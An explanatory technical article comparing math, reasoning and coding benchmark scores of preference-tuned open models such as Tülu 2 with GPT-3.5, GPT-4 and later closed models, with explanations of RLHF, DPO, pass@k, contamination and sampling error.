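# Reasoning, math and coding performance of open preference-tuned models compared with closed assistants

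## What is being compared, and how are math and coding skills tested?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which covers everything they do to it after pretraining. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts with good answers. Preference tuning comes next and trains the model on judgments of which of two answers is better.

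In 2023 and 2024 several research groups post-trained base models with downloadable weights, mainly Meta's Llama models and Mistral's models. They compared the results with closed assistants, which companies offer only as a service, without releasing the weights or training data. The open models compared better on some tests than on others. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied SFT and preference tuning to the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The resulting model, Tülu 2+DPO 70B, won 95.1 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers against those of an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 won 91.2 percent. But on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the open model solved 71.5 percent and GPT-4 solved 95.0 percent. Preference tuning may have widened the math gap, narrowed it or had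 no effect, and most of the gap may already have been present in the base model.

### Three checkpoints of one model

Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing three checkpoints, or saved copies of a model's weights: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after preference tuning. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, Ivison and colleagues measured GSM8K scores of 25.0, 46.0 and 49.5 percent, respectively. SFT therefore supplied 21.0 of the 24.5 points gained in post-training, and preference tuning supplied 3.5. Someone who saw only the first and last scores could wrongly attribute the whole gain to preference tuning. The SFT data also drew on a collection that contains GSM8K's training problems.

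Comparing two finished assistants is riskier still. Meta built its own assistant, Llama 2 Chat 13B, from the same base model, also with SFT and preference tuning, and it scored 9.0 percent on the same test. The forty-point gap between it and the Tülu model could come from the SFT data, the preference data, the training algorithm or the style of answer. Comparing one model before and after preference tuning holds the pretraining, size and SFT data fixed, so any change comes from the preference step. However, that step combines an algorithm, prompts and preference data, and the comparison alone cannot show which of them caused the change.

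Such pairs exist because some groups publish intermediate checkpoints. *Tulu 3* (2024) has separate base, SFT, preference-tuned and final models for Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The final models were trained further with verifiable rewards, which are based on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

### What preference tuning optimizes

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most later work follows. Contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then ranked the model's outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then trained the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

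The mathematics starts from a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_w$, which the judge preferred, and $y_l$, which the judge rejected. A standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, makes the probability of that verdict depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss for the reward model as

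$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of judged pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, which pushes the model to score preferred answers above the others.

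The second stage looks for a language model whose answers score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training has drifted from the reference. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model could drift toward answers that the reward model scores inaccurately, or collapse onto a few high-scoring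 ones. The usual algorithm for this maximization is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

The preference-tuning objective doesn't check calculations or run code. A wrong solution that judges like earns a high reward, so math improves only to the extent that the preferred answers are also sounder.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches for the same optimum by a shorter road. The objective above has an exact solution: take the reference model, multiply the probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

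$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal model and $Z(x)$ the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the reward-model loss leaves an expression with no reward model in it:

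$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $h_w$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, which is positive when the model in training gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the reference does. $h_l$ is the same logarithm for the rejected answer. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty on drift remains implicit in the loss through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At the start the trained model equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the probability of the preferred answer and cutting that of the rejected one to an eighth gives the same loss, because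 the loss depends only on the difference $h_w - h_l$. The loss can therefore fall while the model becomes less likely to write the solution that the data marked as good.

In practice, the two methods differ most in whose answers they train on. Under PPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them, so the feedback addresses the model's current mistakes. Developers can also add math or coding prompts without paying anyone to judge the answers. DPO trains on a stored set of answer pairs, which in open projects were often written by other models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that DPO doesn't need the reward model, slow generation during training or extra "value" network that PPO does, but its fixed data may limit how much the model explores.

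### The tests

GSM8K is the easier of the two main math tests. It comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) and contains 8,500 grade-school problems written by people, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In an invented example, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 9, and the question is how many bags the baker fills. The baker starts with 72 rolls and has 27 left after the sale, which fill 3 bags. Only the final number is graded, so a solution with faulty reasoning passes if that number is correct.

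MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them in the test set. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. A problem in this style would be to count the positive integers below 100 that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and remainder 2 when divided by 5. There are five: 17, 37, 57, 77 and 97. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, treating different notations for the same value, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40 percent and a three-time gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent.

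Coding skill is measured with unit tests, short checks that run the model's program and compare its output with the correct output. HumanEval, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), has 164 problems. The model sees the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and must write the rest. Suppose the description asks for the second-largest distinct value in a list. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-last entry looks right, but for the list 4, 9, 9, 2 it returns 9 instead of 4, so the problem counts as failed. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the public code used to train their models already contained solutions to many existing exercises.

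MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) is larger and simpler than HumanEval. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) describes its 974 tasks for beginners, whose reference solutions have a median length of five lines. Each task comes with three tests, which the prompt includes. Most HumanEval prompts include some examples of input and output, but their number and format vary.

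BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) covers reasoning more widely. It consists of 23 tasks chosen from the more than 200 in BIG-Bench. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that one criterion was to exclude every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater. Some of the remaining tasks involve language, such as working out a date from a description, while others are closer to algorithms, such as evaluating a chain of "and", "or" and "not". Guessing can raise scores considerably, because eight tasks have only two possible answers and five more have at most five, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). BBH still separated the models of 2023, but by 2025 leading models scored above 90 percent and it no longer did.

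### Prompts, worked steps and repeated attempts

A base model has not been trained to answer questions, so if it is given a question on its own, it may continue with a list of more questions. To avoid this, testers use few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples before the test problem and the model continues the pattern. "8-shot" means the prompt has eight examples.

If the examples also show the working, the model tends to write out its own intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight such examples by hand and more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models without any training. The steps also matter in training. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the answer, its score fell from 20.6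 to 5.2 percent. A change in how readily a model writes out its steps can therefore be mistaken for a change in mathematical skill. The Tülu 2 evaluation limits this problem by giving every checkpoint the same eight worked examples on GSM8K.

Coding scores usually come as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number $n$, count the $c$ that pass, and compute for each problem

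$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer, and the benchmark score is the average over problems. If 3 of 10 answers pass, pass@1 is 0.30. For pass@2, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. The shortcut $1-(1-0.3)^2$ gives 0.51, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The full formula is still standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it with an example in which 50 of 200 samples pass, giving a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@10 above 0.9.

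The value of $k$ changes what the test measures. Pass@1 favors models that solve problems reliably, while a large $k$ favors models whose attempts vary, since only one has to succeed. Training can raise one score while lowering the other. When Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning on the same math problems, accuracy with one guess kept rising, but the share solved within 100 guesses peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell.

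### Improving, preserving or taxing a skill

The effect of preference tuning on a skill is the preference-tuned model's score minus the SFT model's score, with the prompt, scoring and $k$ held constant. A clear rise counts as an improvement, a clear fall counts as a tax, and the skill is preserved if the difference is no larger than chance would produce. On HumanEval, a single problem changes pass@1 by 0.6 points.

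An alignment tax is a loss of skill on other tasks caused by training a model to behave as people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues measured this loss in their InstructGPT models by comparing them with base GPT-3. That comparison can understate the loss from preference tuning alone, because gains from SFT can hide it. Tülu 2 70B scored 55.5 percent on GSM8K as a base model, 73.0 after SFT and 71.5 after DPO, so it lost 1.5 points in the preference step despite a net gain of 16 over the base model.

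### The closed models

The open models are compared with dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed both models over time and labeled each release by month and day. GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 and GPT-4-0314 date from March 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and GPT-4-0613 from June, and GPT-4-1106-preview, also known as GPT-4 Turbo, from November. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested all of these under the same settings and warned that leaderboards often copy scores from papers whose prompts and settings differ.

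The warning applies to OpenAI's own numbers. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 57.1 percent for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K with five examples, and mentions a chain of thought only for GPT-4. Ivison and colleagues got 76.0 percent from the March version of GPT-3.5 with eight worked examples. On HumanEval, OpenAI reports 67.0 percent for the GPT-4 base model, while the Tülu 2 evaluation reports 87.0 percent at pass@10 for the June version of the GPT-4 assistant.

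OpenAI says it trained GPT-4 to predict tokens in public and licensed data and then applied RLHF, but it does not disclose the model's size, training compute, dataset construction or detailed training method. It acknowledges that the pretraining data included part of GSM8K's training set. The data also accidentally included portions of BIG-Bench, so OpenAI reported no score on that benchmark. Ivison and colleagues could not rule out that the GPT models had also trained on test questions, which is called contamination. Because OpenAI has not released an SFT checkpoint of GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, outsiders cannot compare these models before and after preference tuning, as they can with the open models.

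## How large was the gap with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and what became of it?

Outsiders can still run the same tests on OpenAI's finished assistants as on an open model, and Ivison and colleagues did so in November 2023. The table gives their results in percent. HumanEval is measured at pass@10, and AlpacaEval is the share of comparisons won.

| Model | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
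| GPT-4-0613 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 88.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0301 | 76.0 | 66.1 | 88.4 | 83.6 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | 71.5 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 95.1 |
| Xwin-LM 70B | 65.5 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 95.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 59.0 | 49.0 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 13B | 49.5 | 49.4 | 48.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 9.0 | 40.3 | 33.1 | 91.4 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 7B | 34.5 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 85.1 |
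| Zephyr-Beta 7B | 28.0 | 44.9 | 54.3 | 86.3 |

Tülu 2+DPO 70B was the strongest preference-tuned open model here on all three skill tests, but it trailed GPT-4 by 23.5 points on GSM8K, 23.1 on BBH and 18.1 on HumanEval. The GSM8K gap looks larger when measured in errors, since GPT-4 failed one problem in 20 and the open model failed almost six in 20.

The reasoning gap nearly disappeared against the March version of GPT-3.5, at 4.5 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on BBH. The coding gap remained, and at 19.5 points it was slightly wider than the gap with GPT-4, because both versions of GPT-3.5 scored a little above GPT-4 on HumanEval. That lead amounts to about two of the 164 problems, so with ten attempts per problem the test could no longer separate OpenAI's models.

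Tülu 2+DPO 70B's coding deficit barely shows in its average over the seven tests in the evaluation, which was 72.1, compared with 72.3 for the March GPT-3.5. One of the seven is ToxiGen, which uses prompts designed to draw out toxic text. The open model produced such text 0.2 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 27.7 percent of the time, which offset much of the open model's coding deficit. On GSM8K, BBH and HumanEval alone, the open model averaged 68.8 and GPT-3.5 averaged 76.8.

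Model size affected the gap more than anything else in the table. Tülu 2+DPO trailed GPT-4 on GSM8K by 23.5 points at 70 billion parameters, 45.5 at 13 billion and 60.5 at 7 billion, but its AlpacaEval score fell by only ten points from the largest model to the smallest. Small models could therefore do very well on chat evaluations while remaining far behind in math. Zephyr-Beta, which a team at Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B with DPO, beat the March version of GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 48 points on GSM8K. Llama 2 Chat 13B scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on AlpacaEval but solved fewer than one in ten GSM8K problems.

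A model could also code as well as a much stronger chat model. Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had pretrained further on code, on their SFT data. The 7-billion-parameter result, Code Tülu 2, scored 68.9 on HumanEval, the same as Tülu 2+DPO 70B, but won 58.0 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, 37 points less than the 70B model. The 34-billion-parameter version reached 82.5 on HumanEval, within 4.5 points of GPT-4. Neither Code Tülu 2 model had gone through preference tuning.

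### Why the chat ratings missed the gap

AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to the same 805 prompts only with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so it never compares an open model directly with GPT-4. When several models win more than 90% of these comparisons, their scores leave little basis for ranking them. Llama 2 Chat 13B leads GPT-4 by one or two prompts out of 805.

Like preference tuning itself, the procedure doesn't include checking calculations or running programs. If the question is how long a journey with a change of trains takes, a clear, friendly explanation that looks complete but gives the wrong time can beat a terse correct one, unless the judge works out the answer independently. Most requests in a test of open-ended writing and advice don't require calculation, so a model can be poor at arithmetic and still lose very few comparisons.

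Longer answers may also have helped the open models. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Nathan Lambert, one of the developers of Tülu 2, notes that language-model judges tend to favor them. On AlpacaEval, the average answer from Tülu 2+DPO 70B was 30 percent longer than GPT-4-0613's, Xwin-LM's was 65 percent longer, and Zephyr-Beta's was two and a half times as long. But length cannot fully explain the scores, since the June version of GPT-3.5 scored 3.3 points lower than Tülu 2+DPO 70B with answers of almost exactly the same average length.

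Lambert also worries that training on GPT-4's ratings and then testing with GPT-4 as judge could count as a form of contamination that is hard to measure. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2+DPO were both trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated.

Human voters rated Tülu 2+DPO 70B less favorably against GPT-3.5 than the GPT-4 judge did. In December 2023, Ivison and colleagues reported that it had the same rating as the March version of GPT-3.5 in Chatbot Arena, where people type their own prompts and compare two models' answers. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, it had beaten that version by 11.5 points. They also warned that training on GPT outputs and evaluating with GPT-4 may inflate scores.

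A GPT-4 judge can still detect weak mathematics when the questions test it. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. Tülu 2+DPO 70B matched GPT-4 in the humanities (9.90 to 9.85) and in extracting information from text (both 9.35), but fell far behind in reasoning (7.00 to 9.30), coding (4.70 to 8.60) and math (4.65 to 8.10). Its overall average of 7.89 was almost the same as the 7.94 of the March GPT-3.5, which was two points better at coding. With only about ten questions per category, small differences mean little, but gaps of three or four points are hard to attribute to chance. Ivison and colleagues did not run the MATH benchmark, so these ratings are the only second measure of mathematical skill in their evaluation.

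### What the developers said at the time

Ivison and colleagues called Tülu 2 competitive with the March GPT-3.5, but wrote that "a large gap with GPT-4" remained in most evaluations, along with a moderate gap with the June GPT-3.5. Their case for parity with the March version was somewhat selective, because it cited results on knowledge, multilingual questions, BBH, chat and toxicity but not on HumanEval, where the SFT version of Tülu 2 70B was 19.9 points behind.

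In their blog post, Ivison and colleagues were blunter about code, listing poor coding among the biggest drawbacks of Llama 2 and attributing it to the pretraining data. They described the project's aim as an open-source equivalent of ChatGPT. By the numbers in the table, that description was fair for conversation and BBH but too generous for programming.

### From Llama 3.1 to the end of 2026

Open models have long since passed the GPT-4 of 2023. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Llama 2 70B scores 113 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126. Among Chinese open models, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3 (released December 2024) scores 133 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (released April 2026) scores 152. Closed models have improved too, so comparisons now usually measure how many months the best open-weight model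 is behind the best closed one.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time from the release of the first public closed model with at least the same score on a general index to the release of the open model's weights. By this method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the leading open model of mid-2024, was 71 days behind. This may understate the lag, because the comparison starts in May 2024, about when those 71 days begin, and an earlier closed model might also have reached that score.

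In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a new kind of model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open-weight model of this type, followed 130 days later by Raschka's count. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* disputes that R1 closed the gap. It uses WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code, on which no open model had caught up with o1 eleven months after o1-preview's release.

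Broader averages give a smaller lag. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months and 8 points between January and May 2026. The lag in months depends a good deal on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as level with an earlier closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grows to six months.

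The most useful separate measurements of mathematics and code come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and three closed American models. Scores are again in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
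|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (math) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 (math) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (code) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (code) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The gap in mathematics has disappeared on these tests, partly because scores are near the maximum. The tests contain 30, 55 and 58 advanced high-school contest problems, and the best and worst of the five models differ by only about one or two problems on each. The prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without an answer format that GLM-5.2's developer recommends.

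The older tests are also too easy now. GPT-4 was only 5 points short of a perfect score on GSM8K in 2023, and HumanEval at pass@10 and BBH no longer separate the leading models. MATH, also drawn from high-school competitions, can hardly rank models that solve 95 percent or more of these newer contests. A tie on any of these tests is weak evidence that two models are equally good at mathematics or programming.

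The size of the coding gap depends on whether developers could have seen the test. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix reported bugs in well-known public software projects. It trails by 36.3 points on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. That is about twice the gap between Tülu 2+DPO 70B and GPT-4 on HumanEval, though PortBench is a far harder task. PortBench is the better guide to general coding skill because developers cannot tune a model to a test they have never seen.

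CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 found the same pattern. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind the leaders. On CAISI's broader set, which includes non-public tests, CAISI (2026) put it eight months behind. CAISI rates all models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. With that 460-point gap, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The ratings cover science, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity as well as math and software.

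Open models made another large advance in the second half of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 that are close to those of the closed leaders. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where models carry out tasks on a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's Sol 88.8. On FrontierSWE, a set of real software-engineering tasks, Kimi K3 scored 81.2 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6. Vendors ran most of these comparisons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 percent on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. CAISI's experience with DeepSeek is a reason for some caution about a developer's own coding figures, but independent testing supports the general picture. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, cites Artificial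 Analysis, an independent tester on whose general index the model scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

The lead changed again within weeks. By December 3, 2026, Raschka listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 on the index used for the lags above. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and such a lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

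Models with similar lags in days can differ greatly in usefulness. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that every four to six months a new open model prompts talk that the gap has nearly closed, and that these models were once almost always Meta's Llamas but now come from China.

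Little of this later progress came from the preference tuning of 2023. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training Kimi K3, which is far larger than any Llama 2 model, with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks.

### Open weights and open data

All these lags are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They don't measure how far fully open models, which also come with their training data and code, trail in math or coding. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Fully open models do exist, though. For example, a public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

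Tülu 2 falls between the two categories. Its developers published their post-training data, code and every checkpoint, so other researchers can look up which math problems the SFT step included. Its base model is Llama 2, for which Meta released the weights but not the pretraining data.

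## How far can these scores be trusted?

A GSM8K score depends on the model's skill, but also on which questions the testers used, how they worded the prompt and whether the model had trained on similar problems. Researchers can estimate most of these other effects, and some are larger than the effect of preference tuning.

### Sampling error

A test is a sample from all the problems its designers could have written. If a model would solve a share $p$ of that larger pool, its score on $n$ randomly drawn problems has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

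$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 percent of scores fall within two standard errors of the true score. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the standard error for a score near 50 percent is 3.9 points, and a model that scores 50 could have a true score from 42 to 58. This calculation assumes one attempt per problem. Pass@10 can be a little less noisy because each problem contributes an estimated probability instead of a pass or fail.

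The Tülu 2 evaluation probably used only 200 GSM8K questions. All fourteen GSM8K scores in the main results of Ivison and colleagues end in .0 or .5, as scores on 200 questions would. On the full test set of more than 1,000 questions, only about one score in five would. The number 200 is an inference, because their appendix mentions only "the test set of GSM". With 200 questions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 0.7 points on the 5,000 test problems of MATH.

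On GSM8K, Tülu 2+DPO 70B scored 23.5 points below GPT-4. That gap is almost seven times its standard error, which is far too large to be chance. The model also scored 4.5 points below the March version of GPT-3.5, but that gap is about equal to its standard error, so the comparison cannot show which model was better.

Two checkpoints of one model can be compared more precisely because they answer the same questions, so the choice of questions affects both scores. Only the questions that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If a training step corrects $b$ wrong answers and makes $c$ right answers wrong on a test of $n$ questions, the score changes by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Tülu 2 70B's score fell from 73.0 to 71.5 after DPO, which on 200 questions is a drop from 146 correct answers to 143. If DPO corrected 7 answers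 and made 10 wrong, the standard error is 2.1 points, compared with 4.5 if the checkpoints had answered separate sets of 200 questions.

The evidence for a real loss would be strongest if DPO had turned three right answers wrong and corrected none, but even then it would be weak. If DPO had no effect, three changed answers would all go the same way one time in four, like three coin tosses. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 3.5 points, or seven questions, which would be convincing only if DPO had turned no more than one right answer wrong. Ivison and colleagues give no error bars, but they released the checkpoints, so anyone can rerun the test and count the changed answers.

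A change of five to seven points on one of these small tests is credible if both scores come from the same questions and no more than a fifth of the results changed. If the questions differ, the change needs to be about ten points. Smaller changes become credible when they recur across model sizes and datasets. A single significant result among twenty comparisons is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce about one.

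### Prompts and settings

Changing the prompt can move a score much further than chance does. Zheng and colleagues gave the March version of GPT-4 eight solved GSM8K examples. It scored 45.7 percent when the examples showed only answers and 92.1 percent when they showed the working. For the March GPT-3.5, the scores were 39.1 and 78.2. GPT-3.5 could therefore appear more than 30 points ahead of GPT-4 if only its examples showed the working. The effect was smaller on BBH, where worked steps raised GPT-4's score from 70.8 to 84.9.

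Including worked examples in the prompt affected scores more than the number of examples did. Going from five examples to eight changed the two March models' GSM8K scores by at most half a point. But with no examples, only a prompt to reason in steps, the June GPT-3.5 fell from 76.3 to 60.2 and the June GPT-4 from 92.1 to 83.9.

Open base models were also more sensitive to prompt wording. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, Zheng and colleagues changed only the labels that mark questions and answers in the prompt. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 74.0 to 55.5, while GPT-4's changed by 0.3 points. This widened the measured gap between them from 18 points to almost 37.

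Automatic grading adds another difficulty, because a program has to find the answer in the model's text. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested DeepSeek's math model deepseek-math-7b-rl with two standard prompts that used different examples and answer formats. The model scored 18.7 percent on GSM8K with one prompt and 76.0 percent with the other, a gap that doesn't reflect a difference in arithmetic ability.

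Coding scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Meta reported 29.9 percent for Llama 2 70B on HumanEval, while Zheng and colleagues got 12.7. Zheng and colleagues sampled code at a temperature of 0.8 and note that high temperatures lower pass@1, especially for base models. In the Tülu 2 evaluation, Ivison and colleagues got 60.1 for the same base model, but at pass@10. The gap between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 on HumanEval is 54 points in Zheng and colleagues' evaluation, 37 in the companies' own figures and 27 in the Tülu 2 evaluation, although the version of GPT-4 also differs.

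Two teams can report the same settings and still get different scores. Ivison and colleagues report 88.4 for the March GPT-3.5 at pass@10 and a temperature of 0.8, while Zheng and colleagues report 72.2. The most likely explanation is that they used different prompts or extracted the code differently. Scores on GSM8K agree more closely. Three teams tested the Llama 2 70B base model with worked examples and got 55.2, 55.5 and 56.4.

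### One attempt or ten

Pass@1 and pass@10 can rank the same models in opposite orders. For example, a model that always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the others would score 70 on both measures. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving each problem would score 30 at pass@1 but 97 at pass@10, because it would rarely fail ten times in a row.

Real models show a milder version of this. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, compared ChatGPT with the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open base model. ChatGPT led by 69.4 to 52.0 at pass@1 and by 88.6 to 82.4 at pass@10, but Code Llama led by 95.0 to 94.0 at pass@100. The comparison slightly favors Code Llama, because Liu and colleagues kept its best result from four temperatures but sampled ChatGPT at only one. Zheng and colleagues found a reversal between two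 OpenAI models. The older text-davinci-003 trailed the March GPT-4 by 57.6 to 66.3 at pass@1 but led by 81.3 to 79.6 at pass@10.

The Tülu 2 table uses pass@10, so it probably understates the coding gap for someone who uses only the first program a model writes. It also gives little evidence about whether tuning made first attempts more reliable.

### Training questions and test questions

GPT-4's pretraining data included part of GSM8K's training set, and Tülu 2's SFT data includes 50,000 examples sampled from a collection of worked solutions that contains that set. Neither fact means that either model had seen the test questions, which could have let it recall answers without solving the problems.

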